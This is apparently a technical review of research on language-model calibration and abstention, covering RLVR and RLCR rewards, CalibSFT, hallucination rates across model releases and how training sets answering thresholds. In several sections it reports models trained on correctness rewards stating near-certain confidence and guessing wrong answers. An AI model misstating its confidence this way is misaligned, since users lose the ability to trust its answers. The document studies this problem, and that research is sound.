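Plain RLVR would give moderate confidence no advantage even if the samples contained it, because its reward doesn't depend on the token's probability. The samples' lack of variety matters more for attempts to fix calibration, because a reward that did depend on this probability would have almost no differences to reinforce.

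The training results fit this account. After GRPO, the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by slightly more, so its average confidence didn't fall.

To find out why the probabilities are so extreme, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token's probability therefore seems to reflect which option the reasoning reached rather than how likely that option is to be right.

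When a model reasons before answering, its uncertainty may lie mostly in which line of reasoning it will write. If so, the probability of the final token is a poor measure of its confidence. A single response can't reveal this uncertainty, but repeated samples could, because different attempts may reach different answers.

But the final tokens may still carry some information about whether an answer is correct. Damani and colleagues also measured the average probability of the answer tokens in their RLVR model. These probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, yet their AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA was the best of any method compared. HotpotQA answers are short phrases rather than single option labels, which may allow the token probabilities to reflect more of the model's uncertainty.

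Yaldiz and colleagues corrected the probability directly by keeping GRPO for the reasoning but training the final token with a cross-entropy loss. The target was 100% on the chosen option when the answer was right and an equal probability for every option when it was wrong. The smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell to 16.0 points with no loss of accuracy, but the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points of accuracy compared with plain GRPO.

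This target leaves some overconfidence by construction. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and there are *K* options, the loss is lowest when the chosen option's probability is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

In the choice between safe and unsafe, a model that is right 80% of the time would learn to put 90% on its answer.

### How reasoning can both help and hurt

The evidence about reasoning models is mixed. Damani and colleagues say that reasoning models tend to be worse calibrated and to hallucinate more than base models, citing several sources including AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. They say this happens especially when the training reward covers only correctness. But they also cite Yoon and colleagues (2025) to support the idea that reasoning about uncertainty improves calibration. Michael and colleagues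 likewise found that, on the life-expectancy questions described earlier, the calibration error of the reasoning models' stated confidence was about a quarter of the other models'.

Both findings can be true because abstention and stated confidence are different signals. Right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, so a reasoning model may attempt questions that it should decline. When asked how sure it is, the same model can still use its written reasoning, which may contain contradictions or two different answers. A model that answers immediately doesn't have this evidence of doubt. The reasoning model could therefore report 30% confidence in its answer to a question that it should have declined.

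Reasoning makes this evidence available, but the model may not use it. The RLVR model trained by Damani and colleagues reasoned before every answer and still stated almost complete certainty. Differences in training might explain why only some reasoning models express uncertainty. Researchers can test this by changing the reward.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues did this with a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. Its reward is the ordinary RLVR reward *z* minus the Brier penalty:

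$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears when *q* = *p*, so honest confidence gives the highest expected score, which is *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

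Rewarding both accuracy and calibration could create a conflict, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, doing this earns 0, less than any honest attempt earns on average. If the penalty were the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the deliberately wrong answer would sometimes earn more. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn an average of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty avoids this problem, and that a similar reward can be built from any other bounded proper scoring rule.

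RLCR doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Since *p*² is above zero for any answer that could be right, even a wild guess gets a slightly higher reward on average than an abstention that counts as wrong. The reward trains a model to guess and state its uncertainty, leaving the user to decide whether the answer is useful.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with plain RLVR and with RLVR plus a classifier. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right. All training used HotpotQA. The last three columns are averages over the six other question sets.

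| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Changing the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also improved discrimination, which the repairs to preference rewards had mostly failed to do. In a separate experiment on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 with RLVR to 0.10 with RLCR.

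The comparison doesn't fully isolate the Brier term, because the RLVR model was never asked to state its confidence during training. HotpotQA may also be a favorable test. The researchers removed one or both key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was visibly missing. It would have no such clue when trying to recall an obscure fact it had only partly learned.

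RLCR's calibration carries over only partly to other question sets. Its ECE on them is 0.21, less than half of RLVR's but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. The classifier's ECE on these sets is close to RLCR's, but RLCR separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

### When confidence collapses onto a few values

A calibration reward can teach a model to state 40% confidence only if the model sometimes does so already. Wang and colleagues asked three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) for ten responses to each problem in a mathematics set. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, and most used one of a few high numbers, whether the answer was right or wrong.

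After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't rise. The model kept using only a few confidence values and mainly changed how often it used each. This can bring average confidence closer to accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

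A simplified model shows why the habit persists. Suppose the model chooses among fixed confidence values, with probability $\pi_i$ of stating value *i*. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and *J* is the average reward over all values, the learning signal for value *i* is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A confidence value that the model rarely states therefore gets a weak training signal, even if that value is the right one. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time, so it should ideally state 50%, but it states 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 50% in only one. The signal in favor of 50% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often.

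Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all responses is 60%.

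Many problems are so easy or so hard that the 50 responses are all right or all wrong, and 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore choose equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model trains on the whole range. It learns the confidence targets from all the chosen responses, but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

These targets aren't ideal for a model that can recognize its errors, because it should state nearly 0% confidence in a wrong answer, not 30%. But they only need to spread out the confidence values before reinforcement learning refines them. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods that reward good confidence estimates, starting with CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved discrimination, while accuracy stayed about the same.

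CalibSFT's target combines how likely the model is to solve a problem with whether one particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by training a model to give one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. If the model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the first estimate has a target of 60% in every attempt. The second has a target of 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the four wrong ones. The reward includes a point for a right answer and a squared-error term for each estimate.

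The Cohere Labs researchers tested this on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method that asks for confidence only once, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The larger model also had the lowest ECE on that set, but its Brier score and AUROC were only competitive. These results are encouraging evidence that calibration rewards still work in somewhat larger models, although 30 billion parameters is small by commercial standards.

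### What leading developers disclose

It is much less clear whether any leading developer trains its released models this way. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a right answer first, not answering second and a wrong answer last. It doesn't specify the size of the gaps between them, which determines the confidence threshold for answering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50%. But the card uses this score to evaluate the finished model, which doesn't show that Anthropic used it as a training reward.

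If developers do penalize errors in training, small differences in the penalty could produce large differences between families. Of two equally calibrated models, one trained with no penalty would answer every question, while one trained with a penalty of 3 would answer only when it was at least 75% sure. A developer can also change the penalty from one release to the next. A reward like RLCR's would instead make a model's stated confidence more accurate while still rewarding it for answering every question.

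## The view that families differ in when they decline to answer

A fourth explanation is that families differ on tests of abstention mostly because developers train their models to require different levels of confidence before answering. On this view, roughly the same questions are hard for models from all developers.

If this view is right, then when one model answers a question and another declines, the one that declines should usually be the model that abstains more often overall. A developer should also be able to change how often a model abstains without changing which questions it can answer correctly.

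### A shared sense of difficulty

The best evidence that models judge difficulty in the same way comes from *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026). The researchers asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer each question in six sets, which covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then compared the yes-or-no replies with how the models actually did. The general-knowledge set was SQuAD, a reading test, with its Wikipedia passages removed so that the models had to answer from memory.

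Yes-or-no replies can hide how similar two models are. Suppose models A and B rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but A answers yes to the easiest 80 and B only to the easiest 50. The ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.5. Yet in all 30 disagreements A answers yes and B answers no, as we should expect if they share a difficulty scale but have different thresholds.

Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous signal lies behind each reply:

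$$\text{model } i \text{ says yes to question } q \iff Z_i(q) > \tau_i$$

Here $Z_i(q)$ is model *i*'s hidden signal of how easy question *q* is, and $\tau_i$ is that model's threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden signals. For A and B it is 1.

The researchers then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that could produce all the correlations between models. If 20 models judged difficulty in unrelated ways, each scale would explain about 5% of the variation. On SQuAD, the leading scale explained about 55%. It explained less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on a set of legal questions, where the researchers counted three or four effective scales. A single shared scale describes factual recall well, but other knowledge tasks only roughly.

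The thresholds differed between models and were fairly stable. A model that often said yes on one set tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. Moran and Whiting describe the Gemini family as consistently the most overconfident. They base this on a chart of how often each model said yes on SQuAD and a mathematics set, which doesn't compare those rates with accuracy. More capable models should say yes more often, so the chart is better evidence that Gemini models had a low threshold than that they were overconfident.

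A model's confidence seemed to reflect little about its own particular strengths. When one model replied that it could answer a question and another replied that it couldn't, the first was hardly more likely to do better. On SQuAD, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. Other models' replies could even predict a model's performance better than its own replies did. The researchers asked Claude 3 Haiku 20 times whether it could answer each SQuAD question, and its share of yes replies predicted which ones it would get right with an AUROC of 0.62. The average reply across all the models reached 0.75. Part of that advantage probably comes from averaging over different models, which cancels some of their individual errors.

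The shared scale is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Its correlation with the questions' actual difficulty for the models was 0.59 across all SQuAD questions, but fell to 0.23 once the researchers left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed or performed alike. Moran and Whiting suspect that the models were judging by surface features, such as a question's length and vocabulary. If so, a developer who raises the threshold will also lose some correct answers to questions that merely look hard.

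In mathematics, by contrast, a model's confidence did predict whether it would beat another model of similar accuracy, but mainly when only one of the two had been trained for reasoning. Reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their replies reported the result of an attempt. The statistical model also fits the mathematics and programming sets poorly, and the paper treats its factor analysis of them as exploratory.

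Moran and Whiting asked for a judgement before any attempt to answer, which limits how far their study applies to abstention, because a reasoning model that declines a factual question has usually tried to recall the answer first. They also took a single yes or no per question, which doesn't distinguish a model that is barely willing to answer from one that is certain. The study can't show where the thresholds come from, although we would expect stable differences between models if post-training sets them.

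### What changes from one release to the next

Successive releases provide a rough natural experiment, and Google's are the most useful because knowledge and abstention changed at different times. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor but had the same hallucination rate, 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lowered the rate to 50% with about the same accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026).

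Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the newer model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for its architecture and training data. New pretraining is therefore an unlikely cause. A change in post-training is the most natural explanation, though the card doesn't describe one.

The table converts the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues published in early 2026 into answers per 100 questions. The models abstained on the remaining questions, except for some that they answered partly correctly. For models with several reasoning settings, the figures are for the highest one listed.

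| Earlier and later model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 39, 56 | 53, 40 | 87%, 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56, 55 | 40, 22 | 91%, 50% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 41, 38 | 49, 32 | 82%, 51% |
| o4-mini, GPT-5 mini | 25, 24 | 60, 41 | 80%, 54% |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 29, 27 | 64, 25 | 90%, 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32, 40 | 32, 28 | 47%, 46% |

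These figures differ slightly from those at launch, when Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement is much the same in both sets. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and lost less than one right answer.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z AI, changed in the same way. Wrong answers fell by 17 to 39 per 100 questions and right answers by no more than 3. The result for GPT-5 mini agrees with the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, in which GPT-5 mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini but also somewhat fewer right ones. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5 mini and o4-mini share a base model, so they are weaker evidence about post-training than the two Gemini models.

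If we assume that both models in each pair knew the same facts, we can estimate how many right answers the later model lost by abstaining more. About 16% of the answers GPT-5.1 no longer gave would have been right, compared with 3% to 6% for the other three later models. The real losses may be higher, because a later model that knows more facts can also gain right answers, which offset some of those it lost by abstaining.

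Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions and gave both more right and more wrong answers, according to the *System Card* (2026) that covers it and Claude Fable 5.1. The two 5.1 models have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

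A nearly unchanged net score means that the extra right and wrong answers roughly balanced. If the two models knew the same facts, Mythos 5.1 was right about half the time on the questions that Mythos 5 would have declined. Those answers were far more valuable than the guesses Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped making, almost all of which would have been wrong. Lowering the threshold this far makes no difference to a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, but it harms a user who loses more.

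Mythos 5.1 was more truthful than earlier models in some other ways. In Anthropic's automated tests, it was less likely to invent a file's contents or falsely claim to have finished a task. Willingness to guess at facts from memory therefore seems partly separate from these habits.

Google's latest models suggest that a threshold for answering can also be too high. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out four weeks later, has a higher hallucination rate (11% against Argon's 4%) but leads AA-Omniscience on net score. The scores that Artificial Analysis lists imply that Argon answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and gave only about 3 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Either Argon declined many questions it could have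 answered correctly, or Carbon has considerably more factual knowledge.

### How developers train a threshold

The simplest method is to find out which questions a model gets wrong and train it to express uncertainty on them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) checked a model's answers to a set of training questions. They then trained it to follow its answer with a statement that it was sure, for questions it had got right, or unsure, for questions it had got wrong. The trained model also expressed uncertainty on questions outside the training set, including on other tasks.

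Meta used a similar method for Llama 3 and describes it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write factual questions about them, and collected several answers to each question. Llama 3 then judged those answers against the passage. When the model kept giving informative but wrong answers to a question, Meta created a training example in which the model declined to answer it.

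Both methods require the developer to choose how unsure a model must be before it declines to answer. A developer who samples ten answers to each question could write "I don't know" only for questions the model always gets wrong, or for every question it gets right fewer than seven times. The second rule teaches the model a much higher confidence threshold for answering.

The mix of examples matters as well, because a model can't perfectly predict which questions it will fail. Suppose the model predicts the same chance of failure for 100 training questions, of which 60 are paired with an answer and 40 with "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match those proportions, so it will learn to abstain on about 40% of such questions. If the developer doubles the number of "I don't know" examples, the proportion rises to 80 out of 140, or 57%.

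That small change can have a large effect. If the model always gives its more likely kind of response, it will answer all of these questions when its chance of declining is 40% and decline all of them when it is 57%, even though its knowledge and sense of difficulty are the same. This may be one reason hallucination rates can change by 40 points between two releases, although no developer has confirmed it.

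Reinforcement learning can also set the threshold, through the penalty for a wrong answer. If a developer uses examples to teach a model to abstain and then trains it on right-or-wrong rewards that give nothing for abstaining, the reinforcement learning can undo some of what the model learned from the examples.

Developers also publish general policies on uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks declining to answer below a right answer and above a wrong one. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, says Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Neither document specifies how confident the model must be before it answers, so Anthropic could train Mythos 5.1 to answer more often than Mythos 5 without changing its constitution.

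Research on Claude's internal workings gives some idea of what such training might change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a factual question. They found internal features that promote declining and are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. When the model recognizes a name, other features suppress this default. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up.

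The researchers tested this account by artificially activating the features for a known answer, and the model then made up an answer about which sport Batkin plays. The mechanism also fails without intervention when the model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. For example, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognizes, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write.

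With this mechanism, training could move the threshold without adding any knowledge, by strengthening or weakening the default. A stronger default would require more evidence of familiarity to suppress it. The mechanism would also explain some of the errors that remain at any threshold, because a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. But the evidence comes from one fairly small model from 2024 and a few kinds of questions. Other families and newer Claude models may use a different mechanism.

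### Refusals that have nothing to do with doubt

Policy refusals, which follow from content rules on matters such as safety or copyright, can look like abstention in a test score, but they come from different training. A developer could make its model much stricter about copyright without changing how it responds when it is unsure of an answer.

Model families differed widely in how often they refused to answer in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. GPT-5 Nano had the highest overall refusal rate, at 18.7%, while Claude and Gemini 3 models hardly ever refused. The copyright refusals mentioned earlier came mainly from OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models. Someone who treated every refusal as an admission of ignorance would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 Nano was the most aware of its limits.

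Scoring each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence doesn't fully solve the problem, because the copyright rule still affects a score that is supposed to measure calibration. A refusal scored this way gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on average. That is worse than the model would have scored if it knew the missing word and gave it with high confidence, but better than if it had been confidently wrong.

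The same confusion could affect AA-Omniscience, which includes questions on health and software. A model that declined a question for safety reasons would lower its hallucination rate just as if it had admitted ignorance. But safety rules probably don't explain the change in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Google DeepMind's own tests, its rate of unjustified refusals on borderline requests differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.08 percentage points, while on AA-Omniscience it abstained on roughly 18 more questions in every 100.

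How often a model abstains also depends on how else it can express uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro left about a fifth of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer, yet it almost never refused on the multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. That test asked for a probability with every answer, so a model could choose an option and report 25% confidence. An answering threshold measured on one test therefore may not apply to another with different ways to express uncertainty.

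### Whether any release improved judgement as well

One objection to this view is that changing a threshold doesn't make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer could reduce errors by making a model decline more often, but users would also lose some correct answers. If families differed only in their thresholds, the numbers of right and wrong answers would always rise or fall together.

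Most of the pairs in the table fit that pattern, and so does the change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped 18 wrong answers for less than one right answer, but this doesn't show that it has better discrimination than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every question, so we can't tell whether it could have picked out its weakest answers. It may already have had the information to do so and never used it. The drop that Artificial Analysis measured from Grok 4 (64%) to Grok 4.20 (17%) is equally hard to interpret, because without the later model's accuracy we can't tell how many right answers it gave up.

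Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't fit the pattern. Compared with Sonnet 4.5, it gave 8 more right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Changing only the threshold for answering could not produce both results. The simplest explanation is that Sonnet 4.6 has more knowledge. If it could correctly answer some questions that Sonnet 4.5 got wrong, its errors would fall even if it were no better at judging its own answers.

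The models' stated confidence suggests that judgement also improved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 had the better Brier score despite slightly lower accuracy. A model that always stated its own average accuracy would have scored 0.207 with Sonnet 4.5's accuracy and 0.214 with Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 4.5 did better than that by 0.024 and Sonnet 4.6 by 0.069. The larger margin must come from better calibration, better discrimination or both, and since ECE fell only from 0.110 to 0.096, discrimination probably accounts for most of it. The test has only 200 questions, so this is suggestive evidence about one pair of models.

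Reasoning can have a larger effect than a new release. The data from Jackson and colleagues include GPT-5 mini at three settings:

| Reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18 | 72 | 88% |
| Medium | 22 | 33 | 42% |
| High | 24 | 41 | 54% |

All three rows describe the same model with the same stored knowledge. Between minimal and medium effort, right answers rose and wrong answers fell by more than half, so some reasoning evidently helped the model recall facts and notice when it couldn't. Between medium and high effort, right and wrong answers both rose, which looks more like a lower threshold for answering. This may be because a model that reasons for longer is more likely to find a plausible answer and give it.

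These results complicate the idea that a developer gives each model one threshold. With the same training, how often a model abstains can vary widely with how long it reasons, and the effect differs between families. Claude Sonnet 4's hallucination rate was lower with reasoning (29%) than without it (41%), while Gemini 3 Pro's was higher at high effort (91%) than at low effort (85%).

Models also seem to have room to improve their judgement of when to answer. Moran and Whiting trained a very simple classifier to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using crude features of the question and of the text the model wrote while deciding if it could answer, such as length and words like "maybe" and "wait". On three of the six question sets, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no replies did. For a Gemini Flash model on the legal questions, the classifier's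 AUROC was 0.79, while that of the model's replies was 0.47, no better than chance. A developer who only raised this model's threshold for answering would lose right answers about as fast as wrong ones. Training the model to use the signs of doubt in its own reasoning could reduce errors while losing far fewer right answers.

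## Which training step changes calibration, and whether the change can be undone

The explanations first differ on the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If reward-based training harms calibration because it drops the pretraining loss, SFT should do little harm because it keeps that loss, and the damage should begin with DPO or reinforcement learning. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model with different methods.

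Four studies come close to such a test. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained Meta's first LLaMA model with SFT and then RLHF. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three published versions of Mistral 7B. *Know When You're Wrong* compared SFT, GRPO and DPO using the same training data. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own attempts and learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each token.

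| Study | Starting model | Training data | Stages compared | Confidence signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, base | General instructions | SFT, then PPO | Token probabilities | SFT raised ECE, PPO added little |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B, base | Instructions, then preferences | SFT, then DPO | Answer frequency | SFT version fairly calibrated, DPO version not |
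| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3 4B, post-trained | The seven test tasks | SFT, GRPO or DPO | Probability of a label or of "Yes" | ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, 0.135 and 0.117 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | Mathematics problems | SFT, GRPO or distillation | Sharpness of token probabilities | Best method depends on when confidence is read |

SFT raised calibration error in LLaMA, left it fairly low in Mistral and cut it by four fifths in Qwen3. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data, the models' starting points and the signal the researchers measured.

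### When supervised fine-tuning does harm

Zhu and colleagues compared LLaMA models trained on equal numbers of examples from two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. A GPT model generated Alpaca's instructions and answers from 175 human-written seed tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's. The researchers measured ECE on MMLU, on ordinary text and on the names in Wikipedia passages. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more. With OpenAssistant, ECE on MMLU was lower than the base model's after one pass through the data, but it rose quickly with further passes.

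This worsening suggests overfitting. Suppose a certain reply suits an instruction 70% of the time, but a small dataset includes the instruction only once, with that reply. Each further pass pushes the reply's probability toward 100%, which lowers the loss on this example while the loss on new text rises. The theory that ties calibration to the pretraining loss concerns loss on new text, so it doesn't predict good calibration here. Zhu and colleagues found that longer pretraining, which uses vast and varied data, mostly improved calibration.

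The researchers suspect that variety also explains the difference between the two sources. When they plotted the answers by meaning, Alpaca's synthetic answers fell into tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's human-written ones spread out more evenly. But human and synthetic answers differ in other ways too, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effects of those other differences.

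LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, prevented most of the damage to calibration. With it, extra passes over the training data often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

*Know When You're Wrong* instead used SFT data that covered the same seven tasks as the test and included examples in which the model judged whether an answer was correct. For mathematics and trivia, the model learned from its own successful answers. Cross-entropy training on "Yes" and "No" directly teaches calibration on the same signal that the researchers later measured. The low ECE of 0.034 shows that SFT with well-chosen targets can produce good calibration, but it provides little evidence about SFT on ordinary conversations.

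SFT therefore has no fixed effect on calibration. Two developers could use it and get opposite results, depending on whose answers they collect and how many times they train the model on them.

### What reward-based training adds

After the third pass through Alpaca, Zhu and colleagues continued training with PPO, using a reward model trained on answers ranked by GPT-4. ECE hardly changed, and they concluded that RLHF helps to maintain calibration. However, they ran PPO with LoRA, which had also made SFT nearly harmless to calibration, so the stable ECE may be due more to LoRA than to RLHF. The model was also already overconfident, which left less room for its calibration to get worse.

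The Mistral comparison is better evidence of harm. Zephyr's developers trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then DPO. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the SFT version it came from, so the cause must lie in the DPO stage. It could be either the method itself or the preference data, which Nakkiran and colleagues couldn't vary separately because they worked with finished models.

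*Know When You're Wrong* also presents GRPO and DPO as harmful, but ECE fell under both:

| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence even if confidence stays the same. This explanation fits the GRPO results, where accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8. It fits the DPO results less well, because ECE fell by 4.6 points but accuracy rose by only 3.1.

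DPO's lower AUROC is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all of the drop comes from one of the seven tests, GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The model got about 94% of those problems right, so the AUROC there is based on relatively few errors.

The starting model also limits the experiment, because Qwen's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning and its confidence was mostly close to 0 or 1. More reinforcement learning on such a model can't show what the method does to a well-calibrated one. None of the four studies runs the experiment that would come closest to settling the dispute, which is to train one copy of a base model with SFT and another with full-strength reinforcement learning on the same questions, then measure both with the same signal.

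### Confidence before and after reasoning

The choice of confidence signal can reverse the conclusion, even within one model. Before, during and after a model's reasoning, Li and colleagues measured how sharply its probabilities concentrated on the most likely next token. This measure can show whether higher confidence goes with success, but it can't show calibration in the strict sense because it isn't a probability.

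The first column below shows how well a model's confidence before reasoning predicted which problems it would solve on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. A model counts as solving a problem if its most common answer over many attempts is right. The other columns give average accuracy on four math tests when the answer is chosen by a vote among all attempts or among only the most confident tenth.

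| Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all attempts | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.613 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.580 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.255 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.734 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. After reasoning, its confidence was the best guide to which attempts to trust. The distilled model's early confidence was useful, but later in its reasoning it became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

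Through most of the reasoning, the SFT model's confidence stayed higher on correct attempts than on wrong ones, so the researchers could stop low-confidence attempts early. On the AIME 2024 competition, doing this with 30% of the usual token budget raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

Rewarding the final answer does little to make a model's first-token probabilities reflect a problem's difficulty. The model may learn to open every solution with the same phrase, which would make its early probabilities sharp whether the problem is easy or hard. But the reward favors whole lines of reasoning that succeed, which could explain why confidence later in a solution separates right attempts from wrong ones.

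Li and colleagues use these patterns to measure confidence only in the part of each attempt where it is reliable. For the GRPO model, they averaged confidence over the last 40% of each attempt. A vote among the most confident 5% of attempts then reached 63.5% accuracy, about 6 points above the ordinary vote. For the distilled model, they used the first 60%, which improved the confidence-based vote but left it below the ordinary one. The general pattern is more convincing than the exact gains, because they chose these ranges on AIME 2024, which is also one of the four tests, and AIME has only 30 problems a year.

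Stated confidence can also differ from token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two generally agree more in larger base models but less in larger instruction-tuned models, where token confidence often approaches 100%. Agreement also improved across successive versions of Llama but worsened across versions of Qwen. A study could therefore rank the two families differently depending on whether it used stated confidence or token probabilities.

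### How much comes from the chat format

Instruct models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, while base models receive plain text. Comparing them can therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects by also giving instruct models the plain prompt. The table shows ECE on MMLU, based on the probabilities of the answer letters.

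| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
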